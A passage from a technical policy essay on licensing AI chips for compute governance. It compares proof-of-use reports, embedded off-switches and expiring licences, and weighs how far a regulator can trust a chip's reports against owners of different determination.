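Suppose the issuer has signed licences 1 to 16 for a chip, and the chip reports that the highest it has redeemed is 14. The chip accepts only higher numbers, so it will now reject licences 1 to 14. It may have used some of them in full, lost part of others in a power cut and skipped a few because the owner loaded the files out of order. The issuer doesn't need to know what happened to each one, because only licences 15 and 16 can still add to the allowance, however many copies of the files the owner has kept.

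One number from the chip therefore replaces a history of dates and logs. This works only if the chip's counter cannot go down and the issuer numbers each chip's licences separately.

### Why the report must include the remaining allowance

If the issuer checked only the number of the last licence redeemed, an owner could hide a stockpile by redeeming licences and leaving the allowance unused on the chip. Suppose each licence adds to the chip's allowance, as in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The issuer sends one licence a week, and the owner redeems each as soon as it arrives but uses the chip for only three weeks in four. After a year, the chip reports that it has redeemed licence 52, the last one issued. With no unredeemed licence files, the owner appears to have no stockpile, even though unused allowance has built up on the chip.

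With an operations meter, the chip would have 13 weeks of allowance left, because an idle chip performs almost no arithmetic. A clock-cycle meter would keep counting during the idle weeks, but about 11 weeks would still remain if the owner left the chip with no program loaded. A clock-cycle meter therefore limits this kind of saving only if the owner leaves a program loaded while the chip is idle.

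The owner would have to leave the chip switched on, since a power cut would wipe the allowance. An idle chip drawing 72 watts uses about 157 kilowatt-hours over 13 weeks, which costs roughly $16 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. That is little to pay for a quarter of a year's computing on a $30,000 chip.

Petrie's 2024 design is less exposed, because a chip never holds more than one licence's worth of allowance. An owner could restart the chip to redeem the next licence file early, but the restart would destroy whatever allowance was left from the last one. One licence could still be a large allowance if each lasted 13 weeks.

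With both figures, the issuer can calculate the chip's stockpile:

*S* = (*n* − *h*) × *L* + *A*

Here *n* is the number of the last licence issued, *h* is the highest number redeemed, *L* is the amount of work in each licence and *A* is the remaining allowance. If the chip in the earlier example has redeemed 14 of 16 weekly licences and has half a week of allowance left, its stockpile is 2.5 weeks. The chip must read *h* and *A* at the same moment. If it read *A* just before redeeming a licence and *h* just after, the report would omit that licence.

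The stockpile *S* can rise only when the issuer signs another licence. Work, power cuts and skipped files reduce it. Redeeming a file in the normal order leaves it unchanged, because that only moves permission from the disk to the chip. An old report would show at least as large a stockpile as a new one, so it would not help an owner get more licences.

Baker and colleagues include a nonce to prevent the use of old signatures. Their scheme depends on it more than licence accounting does, because an owner might want to hide recent work by submitting an old report with a lower count of certificates. In licence accounting, owners want to show that they have used more licences, so an old report would not help them. The nonce still provides evidence that the chip exists and still has its key, but the issuer can safely send nonces well in advance. A courier could therefore deliver the next round's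 nonces with this round's licences.

### A ledger for one chip

The following ledger covers one chip for six weeks. Each licence allows a week's work, as measured by an operations meter, and the issuer will not let the stockpile exceed two weeks. The chip reports at the end of each week, after loading its next licence if the current one has run out. All amounts are in weeks of work.

| Week | What happens | Highest licence redeemed | Allowance left | Unredeemed files | Stockpile reported | Issuer's response | Stockpile afterwards |
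|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Owner registers the chip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Issues 1 and 2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | Works all week | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Issues 3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Sits idle, switched on | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | Issues none | 2.0 |
| 3 | Works all week | 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Issues 4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | Loses power briefly at midweek | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Issues 5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | Works all week | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Issues 6 | 1.5 |
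| 6 | Fails and sends no report | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None | Issues none | At most 1.5 |

In week 2, the issuer sends no new licence, because the chip has used nothing and its stockpile is still at the ceiling. The owner loses no working time, because the chip still has enough licences for two full weeks. An issuer that sent licences automatically would have added another file to the owner's disk. If the meter counted clock cycles, the idle week would have used about a sixth of a licence even with no program loaded. That would have left a stockpile of about 1.8 weeks, still too high for another whole licence.

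The power cut in week 4 destroys half of licence 3. The chip restarts, redeems licence 4 and works for the rest of the week. The issuer has granted four weeks of permission and can see that half a week remains, so 3.5 weeks are gone, but the chip did only three weeks' work. The issuer can infer the loss because 1.5 weeks of permission went in a single week, more than the chip would normally use. But if the chip had sat idle after the restart, it would have sent the same figures as a chip that had worked all week and lost nothing. Whether permission was used or lost makes no difference to a halt, but it matters if the owner asks for the lost permission back.

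In week 6 the issuer hears nothing from the chip. It may have failed, or the owner may have disconnected and moved it. The issuer signs no more licences for it, and the ledger keeps the 1.5 weeks as outstanding until someone establishes that the chip has failed. If the owner is hiding a working chip, it can run for at most another 1.5 weeks.

Baker and colleagues list steps for dealing with ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification, through focused investigation, to a precautionary shutdown of some or all of a party's chips. One chip among 10,000 that stopped reporting would hardly justify more than a request for clarification, but if 500 stopped in the same week, the issuer would have good reason to send an inspector.

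### The limit on running time after a halt

If the issuer never lets a chip's stockpile exceed a ceiling *C*, the chip can do at most *C* more work after the last licence is issued. This limit does not depend on how long the scheme has run or how often the chip has been idle.

With automatic weekly licences, the developer in the earlier example, whose 100,000 chips run three weeks in four, had saved 218 million chip-hours after a year, enough for about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. With proof of use and a two-week ceiling, it could have saved at most 34 million, enough for about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Each chip would have received at most 41 licences in the year instead of 52. If the developer had a compute permit for the full amount, the other 11 weeks of compute per chip would still be in its permit account, which the issuer can freeze at once.

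The ceiling still has to allow the reserve that the owner needs. A site that has to run for a time *O* without contact needs a ceiling of at least *O* + *L*, because it may have just started its current licence when it requests the next. With weekly licences, a data centre that a courier visits once a month might need a ceiling of five weeks. That would allow 100,000 chips to perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations after a halt. The issuer could set a lower ceiling for data centres with a reliable connection.

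Proof of use also makes smaller licences more effective. The chip in the earlier example could save up 91 automatic one-day licences in a year. With an eight-day ceiling, it could never hold more than eight at once, and its site could still go a week without contact.

An owner can still keep undated files for years, so the ceiling does not limit when a chip does its remaining work. With weekly licences and a two-week ceiling, those files could allow one or two weeks of computing per chip.

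### What proof of use does not show

The report shows that the owner can't use certain permission later. It gives very little information about what the chip did with it.

A chip can use up a clock-cycle licence while an idle program sits in its memory, or lose it by restarting. An owner who told the regulator that a thousand chips had spent a month on medical research could therefore show the expected licence use without having done the research. Busy chips also differ greatly in how much work they do. Baker and colleagues note that the share of a chip's capacity in use can vary from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, the hardware and how well engineers have set it up.

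The ledger could still help an inspector check a company's account of its work. Baker and colleagues describe compute accounting, which compares the chip-hours a company has used with the number its declared projects should have needed. Suppose licences show that a company's H100s used 10 million chip-hours, and the company declares a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The inspector assumes that the chips ran efficiently, say at 50 per cent of peak speed, so that the company can't pass off extra work as wasted time. The run would then account for about 5.6 million chip-hours, leaving 4.4 million unexplained, enough for another 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

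An honest company might have managed only 35 per cent, in which case the declared run took 7.9 million hours. Inefficiency would then explain more than half of the apparent gap. The licence total is useful as an upper limit on what the company could have done, but the inspector would need other evidence to explain the rest of the gap.

More capable hardware could provide some of this proof. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes enclosing each AI chip with a secure processor that monitors the data going in and out. The processor would issue signed "receipts" describing what the chip had processed and how, and could also confirm that a chip had been idle or offline. This would do far more than a firmware meter, and the report estimates that it would take several years to research and develop.

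A licence report also does not show where the chip is, since an owner could send the nonce to a smuggled chip abroad and return its signed reply. Petrie suggests that if inspectors find chips missing from a data centre, the regulator should stop issuing licences for them. With a two-week ceiling, those chips would have at most two weeks of work left. The report does not identify the chip's user, who could be the owner, a customer or an intruder.

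### Chips that are sold, repaired or rented

Each licence works on only one chip, so it stays with that chip when the owner sells it. The ledger should therefore keep one continuous record for each chip, whoever owns it. If the issuer opened a new record for the buyer and restarted the numbering at licence 1, a chip that had already redeemed licence 14 would reject the new licence.

Someone also has to record the new owner. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes a registry that owners would update with the new owner and location at every sale, and estimates that governments could set one up in less than a year if they had the political will. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes recording each chip's owners and declared uses from the factory onwards, with auditors comparing those declarations with usage logs. The issuer could ask both parties to confirm a sale, since a seller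 might otherwise name a company that never received the chips. It could also give the buyer a nonce and ask for the chip's signed reply, which would show that the buyer could communicate with the chip but not that the chip was in the buyer's building.

If the cloud company in the earlier examples sold 2,000 chips with two weeks of permission on each, it would hand over 672,000 chip-hours that it had drawn from its own permit. The buyer could pay for them as part of the price, or the seller could surrender the licences before the sale and ask the issuer for a refund.

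An owner who surrenders unused licences needs to supply more evidence than an ordinary report contains. Suppose a chip has redeemed licence 14 and the owner wants to return 15 and 16. The issuer could send licence 17, which allows no work, and redeeming it would void 15 and 16. But if the chip then reported only that its highest redeemed licence was 17, the issuer could not tell whether the owner had already used 15 and 16 and was claiming a refund for work already done. The chip would have to record in a single step that it had gone directly from 14 to 17 and had given up its remaining allowance. It would then sign a report of both facts. The issuer could then credit the unused amount to the company's permit account and reissue it as licences for other chips.

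Cisco's return code for network equipment does a similar job, but Petrie's design has no equivalent. The firmware would need a new type of file and a way to load it on request, because the chip checks for licences only when it starts up or its licence runs out.

A chip sent for repair loses its remaining allowance when the owner disconnects it, but undated licence files will work again when it comes back. If the manufacturer sends a replacement, the new chip has a different device ID, so it cannot use those files. The issuer has to open a new record for it and close the old one.

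A failed chip cannot sign a surrender report, so the issuer would have to rely on other evidence, such as the manufacturer's confirmation that it had received the broken chip. Without any check, an owner could report working chips as failed, claim refunds for their licences and still use them. The simplest policy would be to give no refunds. If 100 of the 10,000 chips failed in a year, each with two weeks of permission left, the company would lose 33,600 chip-hours, less than 0.1 per cent of its permit for 60 million. With automatic licences and no ceiling, a single failed chip might have months of permission left, and owners would have much more reason to argue for refunds.

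A cloud company may rent the same chip to several customers in one week, but the chip's report would show only their combined computing. The company could request all the licences itself, draw them from its own permit and include the cost in its prices. If the regulator wanted to count each customer's computing, it would also need the company's rental records.

According to Ansari, cloud companies already record chip-hours and the types of chip each customer uses, mainly for billing, and regulators could use this information now. However, each company has records only for its own customers, so a customer could stay below a limit by dividing work among several companies. The records also leave out organisations that run their own chips.

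If the meter counted running time, the ledger and the bills could be checked against each other. Suppose the ledger shows that a cloud company's chips used 5 million chip-hours in a month, and the company billed customers for 4.6 million. The other 400,000 might be idle time, the company's own work or a customer it had not declared. If it had billed for 5.5 million instead, either it had overcharged its customers or some of its chips had run without using up licences. The latter would suggest that someone had tampered with the meters.

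### What the issuer learns about the owner

A licence report contains no data, code or model, but a series of reports from every chip would still reveal how heavily the chips were being used. If 20,000 chips that had been half idle all began using up their licences at full speed in the same week, the issuer could guess that a large training run had started. When they slowed down again, it would know roughly how long the run had taken. An operations meter would show this most clearly, because it counts only arithmetic. A thief could also use the firmware versions in the reports to find data centres that had not yet fixed a known security flaw.

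O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaked information about AI projects could help competitors, and that even the fear of leaks might push developers to move faster. They expect governments and militaries to be especially reluctant to report on their own chips. They also cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to access voice messages. It never came into wide use, partly because of privacy concerns. Like the Clipper chip, a licence report would require owners to accept a government function inside their hardware, though it would expose far less information.

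The issuer could ask for less information by having the chip do the calculation itself. It would send the chip the number of the last licence issued and the ceiling along with the nonce, and the chip would sign only a yes or no to whether it had room for another licence. That would hide the exact allowance, but not the approximate total. If the issuer has signed 41 weekly licences for a chip and knows that no more than two weeks remain, then the chip has used or lost between 39 and 41 weeks of permission. Larger licences would make this estimate less precise, but a halt would take longer.

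A company could also use the secure processors that Petrie and colleagues propose to merge the receipts from all its chips into one that gave only a total, or showed only whether the total was above some threshold. For licence accounting, the issuer would do better to ask whether every chip had less than two weeks of permission left than to ask about the total. If 10,000 chips together had less than 20,000 weeks, the average would be below two weeks, but 1,000 of them could hold almost all of that time and each run for nearly 20 weeks.

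Even then, the issuer would see which chips needed new licences, because it signs a separate file for each. To avoid revealing this, the issuer would have to give a trusted device at the data centre a bulk allowance to distribute among the chips. An owner who broke into the device could license every chip in the building for as long as the allowance lasted.

The issuer could limit access to the information in simpler ways. One office could keep the ledger by device ID while another kept the register of owners, so that neither could follow a particular company without the other's help. O'Gara and colleagues recommend sharing data with as few people as possible, and only with the owner's knowledge and consent. Petrie and colleagues also want the owner to review anything that leaves the site. An owner could easily read a five-field report before sending it, but refusing to send it would be harder,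 because the chip would stop when its current licences ran out.

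## Licences tied to a fresh request or an expiry date

With proof of use, an issuer limits the saving of licences by checking how much permission each chip has left. It could instead make saved licences stop working, either by signing them only in reply to a request the chip has just made or by giving them an expiry date. Neither method requires owners to report past use, but signing on request needs frequent two-way contact with the chip, and expiry dates need a clock that the owner cannot set back.

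### A new request at every start

As a fallback for chips with no protected memory to spare, Petrie suggested that they request permission each time they start. The owner passes the chip's request to the issuer, who signs and returns it. The chip can then perform a set number of operations before it needs to send another request.

The chip includes a nonce in each request to make sure that the permission it receives is new, whereas in a proof-of-use report the issuer chooses the nonce to make sure that the report is new. The chip needs to remember the nonce only until the reply arrives, so ordinary working memory is enough. After a restart it generates a different nonce, so any reply the owner has saved will contain the wrong number.

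An owner therefore cannot stockpile large numbers of licences. Petrie does not work out how long such a chip could run after a halt, but the description implies a limit. If the chip makes a request only when its allowance has run out, it never holds more than one authorisation. However, it would have to stop and wait for each reply, which would hold up a training run on thousands of chips. If it could make a request while still working, the owner could have one authorisation in use and a signed reply ready to load. With weekly authorisations, the chip could then do up to two weeks' work after a halt.

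The main drawback is the delay after a power cut, because a chip that needs a fresh reply has to wait for the issuer. An owner with spare licence files can restart a chip at once. Suppose a courier visits an isolated data centre every four weeks. The requests would leave on the first visit after the power cut and the replies would arrive on the next, so the chips would be idle for four to eight weeks unless someone made a special trip.

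### Thousands of switches on one chip

In September 2025, Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposed moving this exchange from the firmware into the chip's circuits, because an attacker who gets past a firmware check defeats the whole scheme. The design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip.

Each block has a random number generator, a signature checker, a counter for its allowance and the issuer's public key, which is fixed in its wiring. It also contains a small piece of logic that the chip needs to work. One block might add numbers, while another sends data left or right depending on the first digit of its address.

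A block's allowance starts at zero when the chip is switched on. The block generates a 128-bit nonce, which the owner passes to the issuer. A correctly signed reply adds a set amount to the allowance, and each operation the block performs reduces it by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

A chip with many halted blocks would give faulty results, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging nearby circuits. The paper mainly considers a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Such a project might edit circuits with a focused ion beam, but it would need thousands of precise edits on every chip. Ansari points out that the blocks are a weakness because they lie exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

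The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

The paper also estimates how many replies an issuer might sign in five years, to show that nonces would not repeat. Its footnote multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two replies per block per day and 1,825 days, and gives about 36 × 10<sup>12</sup>, but the correct product is 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>. The printed total fits 10,000 blocks per chip, the number used in the paper's estimate of chip area.

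The error makes no practical difference, because even with the larger total, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. If all ten billion blocks on those million chips generated a new nonce every second, an attacker who had kept every old reply could expect to unlock a block about once every 30 million years.

The number of blocks matters more for communication. A nonce is 16 bytes, so a chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes per round and a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. The paper's figure of about 10 kilobytes is closer to that of the 1,000-block chip. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the 10,000-chip data centre in the earlier examples would send 1.6 gigabytes per round, compared with a few megabytes of proof-of-use reports, and the issuer would have to sign 100 million replies.

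According to the paper, this outgoing data may worry the owners of isolated data centres. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so an inspector could not easily tell whether someone had hidden stolen information among them.

### Saving allowance on a chip that stays on

As it stands, the embedded off-switch does not end stockpiling, because an owner could still build up allowance on a chip that stayed switched on. The paper does not discuss this problem. It sets no maximum for the allowance, does not require a block to use up its allowance before generating another nonce, and leaves the issuer's decisions out of scope.

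Suppose each licence allows a week of computing. After loading one, the owner can collect the next nonce and request another licence. If the issuer signed every request, the owner could load a year's allowance in a day.

The issuer could sign no more than one reply per chip per week, but this would only slow the saving of unused allowance to 13 weeks' worth a year, as in the earlier example. A weekly limit would work if the allowance ran down with time instead of operations. A chip left on for a week would then use up a week's allowance whether or not it did any work, and a chip switched off would lose all its remaining allowance.

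A cap built into each block on the allowance it can hold would be more direct. With a one-week cap, the owner could still keep one signed reply for the block's current nonce and load it when the allowance ran low, so the chip could do at most two weeks' work after a halt.

Designers could set this ceiling by choosing the counter's size. A block that performs 1.7 billion operations a second performs about 10<sup>15</sup> in a week, which fits in a 50-bit counter. If that counter stopped at its highest value instead of returning to zero, it could hold at most 7.7 days' work. A 64-bit counter, which is a common size, could hold more than 300 years' work.

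To enforce a weekly limit, the issuer must also know which chip each request comes from. In the main design, the blocks contain no secret key that an attacker could extract, but this also means the issuer can't verify which chip produced a nonce. An owner with idle registered chips could submit nonces from smuggled chips instead and use the resulting licences on the smuggled chips. The paper suggests adding some blocks that share a secret key with the issuer. This would make the substitution harder, because the issuer would sign the licence with the registered chip's key and the smuggled chip would reject it.

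The paper also proposes that some blocks build each nonce from their own ID and a count of the licences they have used, in case a random number generator proves unreliable. About 2,000 antifuses, which are write-once memory elements, could count daily licences for five years. But an owner could predict these nonces, ask the issuer to sign next year's today and save the replies. A chip would need enough blocks with random nonces to make the saved replies useless on their own.

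Petrie's off-switch exists only as a design, but El-Hadedy built and tested a related gate on a small programmable chip (*WADJET*, 2026). A separate board approves each job, and the gate keeps the job from the processor until it has checked the whole approval. In tests, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

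Approvals issued before a restart no longer worked afterwards, because a restart loads a new key. Within a session, however, the gate checks only that job numbers rise, so software could hold back approved jobs and run them later in order. The experiment shows that a circuit can block work until it receives valid permission, but it did not include physical attacks. The gate also approved individual jobs, whereas a chip licence covers an amount of computing.

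### Expiry dates

Suppose an issuer signs a licence for each chip every week, and each licence lets the chip run until two weeks after signing. The chips must then stop within two weeks of the last signature, however many licences the owner has kept. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same number as under proof of use with a two-week ceiling. The issuer would also know when the computing would end, which it would not know with undated licences.

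Expiry dates are less convenient for honest owners, who lose any licensed compute they do not use in time. An expiry date alone also does not limit how much work the chip does before that date, so an issuer enforcing a compute permit would also need a meter or have to assume that every licensed chip ran all the time.

The fullest version of this idea is the "operating license" in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (FlexHEG), which proposes chips with supervising processors. The licence could cover all use of a chip or only certain actions, such as very large training runs. Authorities could even require separate approval for a particular run.

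*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also proposes that each licence state the oldest firmware version the chip may use. Owners would then have to install new rules and security fixes to keep their chips running. With three-month licences, owners could put off an update for three months, but shorter licences would mean more work for them.

The supervising processor could measure the time since the last licence with a secure clock or by counting cycles. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly leave a chip with a cycle counter idle to save licensed time for later, and they suggest requiring usage reports. Without a secure clock, an operating licence therefore has the same weakness as Petrie's licence files and needs the same proof of use.

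If several governments had to sign each renewal, all the chips would stop if they could not agree. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider letting some of the governments extend the current firmware's life. But a government could agree to stricter rules and then secretly sign an extension of the old rules for its own data centres. In a halt, that would have the same effect as a stockpile of licences. As one remedy, they suggest keeping each signing key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs, so that the device could not approve two conflicting versions.

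### A clock the owner cannot set back

Streaming devices already have trouble with expiry dates. *A Hybrid Edge-Cloud Architecture for Low-Latency Entitlement Verification in Resource-Constrained Devices* (Nagare, Sabbineni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores a signed record of what a customer may watch. The record lasts 24 hours, and the device starts to renew it when less than six hours remain. But clocks in cheap devices often drift or reset after a long period without power, which can make an expired record look valid. If the device notices a large change in its clock when it starts, it ignores the record and contacts the server, which would be impossible for an AI chip at an isolated site.

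For an AI chip, a clock that goes back is a much more serious problem than one that stops. Suppose a licence signed on 1 June expires on 15 June. If the chip's clock stops whenever the power is off, the owner could switch the chip off on 1 June and run it for two weeks in December, which delays the computing but does not add to it. If the clock returns to 1 June at every start, the owner could restart the chip every 13 days and keep using it indefinitely on the same licence.

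The chip could save the time every hour and never start from a time earlier than the last one saved. It would also have to add an hour to the saved time at each start. Otherwise, the owner could restart the chip every 59 minutes and the saved time would never advance. Like a saved allowance, the saved time would need protected memory that the chip could rewrite.

A battery would keep the clock running when the main power is off. In the FlexHEG design that Petrie and colleagues outlined in 2024, the supervising processor already has a battery for its tamper sensors, which would protect the clock too. If both the main power and the battery failed, the device would treat this as tampering, which could disable the chip permanently. So an owner could not stop the clock by removing the battery, but a flat battery might ruin an honest owner's chip.

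Rajaraman and colleagues propose location leases, which are licences that expire after a very short time. An earlier design by other researchers erased the key of any chip that failed a location check. Under the new scheme's time limit, about one in a thousand checks on an honest chip would fail by chance, so erasing keys would eventually disable honest chips. With leases, a failed check stops the chip for at most one lease period, and the verifier flags a chip only if it fails nine of its last 1,000 checks. Rajaraman and colleagues have tested the timing only in simulation.

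### How the designs compare

The following table compares the designs with proof of use. It assumes that licences or replies are weekly, that proof of use has a two-week ceiling, and that licences with an expiry date last two weeks. Most entries are inferences from the published designs.

| | Proof of use | Request at each start | Embedded off-switch | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run after a halt | Two weeks' work, possibly years later | One or two weeks' work, if the chip stays on | No limit as published; two weeks' work with a one-week ceiling | Two weeks, with a known end date |
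| Contact with issuer | Two-way, for each licence | Two-way, for each reply and after each restart | Two-way, for every block and after each restart | One-way |
| Protected memory | Licence counter and signing key | None for licences | None for licences in the main design | Battery-powered clock or saved time |
| Isolated sites | Suitable, with a higher ceiling | Poor, because restarts need a reply | Poor, with far more data to send out | Suitable, with longer licences |
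| Brief power cut | Chip redeems a spare licence | Chip waits for a reply | Chip waits for replies | Chip continues if its clock is right |
| Issuer unreachable | Chip runs until its reserve is used up | Chip runs until its authorisation is used up | Chip runs until its allowance is used up | Chip runs until the expiry date |
| Changes to the chip | Firmware, if it has enough fuses and can sign reports | Firmware | New silicon | Firmware if it can save the time securely; otherwise new hardware |

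Requesting a licence at each start would suit a data centre with a reliable connection, especially if its chips have few spare fuses. Expiring licences would suit an isolated site better, because no data has to leave the site. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering them through a data diode, a link that physically lets data travel in only one direction. Each licence would still have to last until the next delivery, so halting the chips could take that long.

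The embedded off-switch should be the hardest of these to defeat by physical attack, but it would take the longest to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, from the time a manufacturer starts work. If the off-switch took as long and a manufacturer started in December 2026, chips with the off-switch would displace older ones between mid-2030 and late 2034. Firmware licences could cover existing chips in the meantime.

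An issuer using any of these designs might still want proof of use, to refund unused permission or check a company's account of its work. *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests that security blocks could later keep a signed log of the computing they had allowed. Each block would then need its own secret key. The main design omits such keys so that attackers can't steal them.

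## Whether a regulator can trust what the chip reports

A payment card holds a secret key that its owner is not supposed to be able to read, and the bank trusts what the card signs with that key. Licence accounting would require a regulator to trust an AI chip in the same way, but the chip's owner might be a government with its own laboratories and strong reasons to cheat. O'Gara and colleagues note that much existing research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, and its methods may not carry over easily to chips that draw hundreds of watts.

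### What a truthful report depends on

A licence report is reliable only if four parts of the chip work as designed. The private key must be unreadable, because anyone who copied it could sign reports on an ordinary computer. The firmware must be genuine and up to date, the meter must count all the chip's work, and protected memory must keep the number of the last licence redeemed.

The following table compares these requirements with Nvidia's H100, as Petrie, Ansari and O'Gara and colleagues describe it and similar chips.

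| Requirement | What the owner could do without it | What current chips have | What is missing or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable signing key | Sign false reports | A key fused into the chip at manufacture | How well the key would resist a specialist laboratory |
| Genuine, current firmware | Make the chip report any figure | Secure boot, and counters that block old firmware | Whether the firmware has undiscovered flaws |
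| Accurate meter | Do work that the chip never counts | Counters for operations, memory traffic and power | A meter that users cannot reset |
| Protected memory | Redeem old licences again | One-way fuses | How many fuses are free |

Nvidia designed the H100's security features mainly for cloud computing, where customers want to keep their data private from the cloud company and from each other. Ansari quotes the RAND paper's conclusion that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Researchers have published physical attacks on several commercial attestation systems, and the makers have generally replied that their products are not meant to withstand such attacks.

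The four parts do not matter equally. If an owner copied a chip's signing key and falsely reported that the chip had used every licence, the chip would still need genuine licences to run, and the issuer could refuse to sign licences for more than one week's work per chip per week. The owner of a chip that ran three weeks in four could then stockpile 13 weeks of licences in a year, the same as if the issuer had sent them automatically. If the chip never ran, the owner could stockpile 52 weeks of licences.

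An owner who disabled the meter could do far more damage, because the chip might run indefinitely on a single licence. Someone who could reset the protected memory could reuse old licences with the same result. A halt would not stop either chip. This supports Petrie's ranking of secure firmware and memory above proof of use.

The secrets most valuable to an attacker are signing keys kept outside the owner's chips. An attacker with the manufacturer's firmware-signing key could sign meterless firmware that every chip of that model would accept, and one with the licence issuer's key could sign unlimited licences.

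Someone could also tamper with the chip before the owner receives it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to confirm that a factory has made a chip as designed. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends combining several. According to O'Gara and colleagues, as chips grow more complex, it becomes harder for an attacker to find and alter a security feature, but also for a defender to find a hidden change.

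### How determined the owner is

The 2024 CNAS report distinguished three settings in which a chip might have to withstand attacks by its owner. The settings differ in how much the owner will spend on an attack and how much it fears being caught. CNAS did not apply them to licence reports, so the examples and conclusions here are inferences.

In a *minimally adversarial* setting, the owner will spend little on cheating and is keen to avoid being caught. A cloud company under the regulator's own jurisdiction might fit this description, because it could lose customers and its reputation. Ansari expects commercial cheats to concentrate on weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, which secure boot and signed firmware can largely address. If the manufacturer also added a meter that users could not reset, the issuer could reasonably believe the whole report: which chip sent it, which firmware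 the chip ran, which licences the chip had redeemed and how much allowance was left.

In a *covertly adversarial* setting, the owner will spend heavily on an attack but wants to hide it. The owner could be a government that has signed an AI treaty and plans to secretly exceed its limits. Its laboratories might defeat the protections on some chips, so a valid signature would no longer prove that a particular report was true. The issuer could still have some confidence in the total for a large group of chips if tampering left marks that inspectors had a good chance of finding.

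In an *openly adversarial* setting, the owner, such as a military laboratory with smuggled chips or a government that has left a treaty, will spend a great deal and does not care who finds out. It would have no reason to report honestly, or to report at all if it had disabled the meters. The issuer could rely only on its own record of the licences it had signed and on the difficulty of attacking each chip, which might still be considerable. Ansari argues that even a state would find it uneconomic to alter thousands of chips one at a time, and Petrie's embedded off-switch has many security blocks for the same reason. A flaw or hidden change common to every chip would be much more useful to the attacker.

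One owner can move between these settings. A company or government that reported honestly for years might decide, on the day of a halt, that it no longer cared about being caught. Its earlier reports would still be good evidence of how many licences it had left, but much weaker evidence that its chips would stop when those licences ran out, because it could wait until the halt to attack the meters. The issuer therefore needs protections that would take longer to defeat than the halt is meant to last.

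### How ready the technology is

Ansari rated the feasibility of metering, attestation and licensing in April 2026, after reviewing research on AI governance and hardware security. The ratings have four levels, adapted from the nine-step technology readiness scale, which engineers use to track an invention from idea to working product. "Currently deployable" corresponds to steps 7 to 9, "near-term" to steps 4 to 6, "requires R&D" to steps 2 and 3, and "speculative" to step 1. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

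| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Metering of operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Attestation using existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Attestation that can resist a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Licensing through legal reporting rules | Currently deployable |
| Licensing enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |

These ratings rest on published documents, not tests of chips, so they are only as good as the public record. Ansari's ratings for attestation and hardware licensing depend on whether a mechanism could withstand a serious attack. Petrie's estimate that a programmer could write basic licensing firmware in three months was for a first version that works. This difference in standards mostly explains why the ratings may seem to contradict Petrie's estimate.

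The CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years covers only the time needed to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari, citing the same report, adds four years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread. If firms began in December 2026, they would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and the chips would be sufficiently widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. These are estimates of engineering effort, and they assume the firms want to do the work.

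CNAS also called for "red-teaming", in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and suggested a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips. Red teams have had little to test so far, because no working prototype of an on-chip meter exists and El-Hadedy's tests of a job-approval gate left out physical attacks. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that attackers could get around both chip features and external monitoring devices until research had made substantial progress.

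Chip location is the exception. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that researchers have built a basic location check for the H100 and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own.

### Making tampering easier to detect

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of physical protection. A tamper-proof chip would defeat every relevant attacker. A tamper-resistant chip is too expensive for some attackers to break, but not all. A tamper-evident chip may not stop an attack, but it lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that one has happened. A chip can also respond to tampering, for example by deleting its keys.

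CNAS recommended tamper evidence as an intermediate goal because it would be easier to achieve than tamper-proofing and could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Tamper evidence is most useful in the covertly adversarial setting, where the owner has something to lose from discovery. It adds little in the openly adversarial setting, because the issuer already knows what a broken seal would show.

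A sealed enclosure can provide evidence of tampering by using sensors or a fine wire mesh to detect an intrusion. Such sensors normally need power, so an attacker might wait until the chip is disconnected. O'Gara and colleagues describe an enclosure that avoids this problem by generating a secret key from its own tiny manufacturing variations. Opening the enclosure, even with the power off, disturbs those variations, so the chip can no longer recreate the key or read the data it protects.

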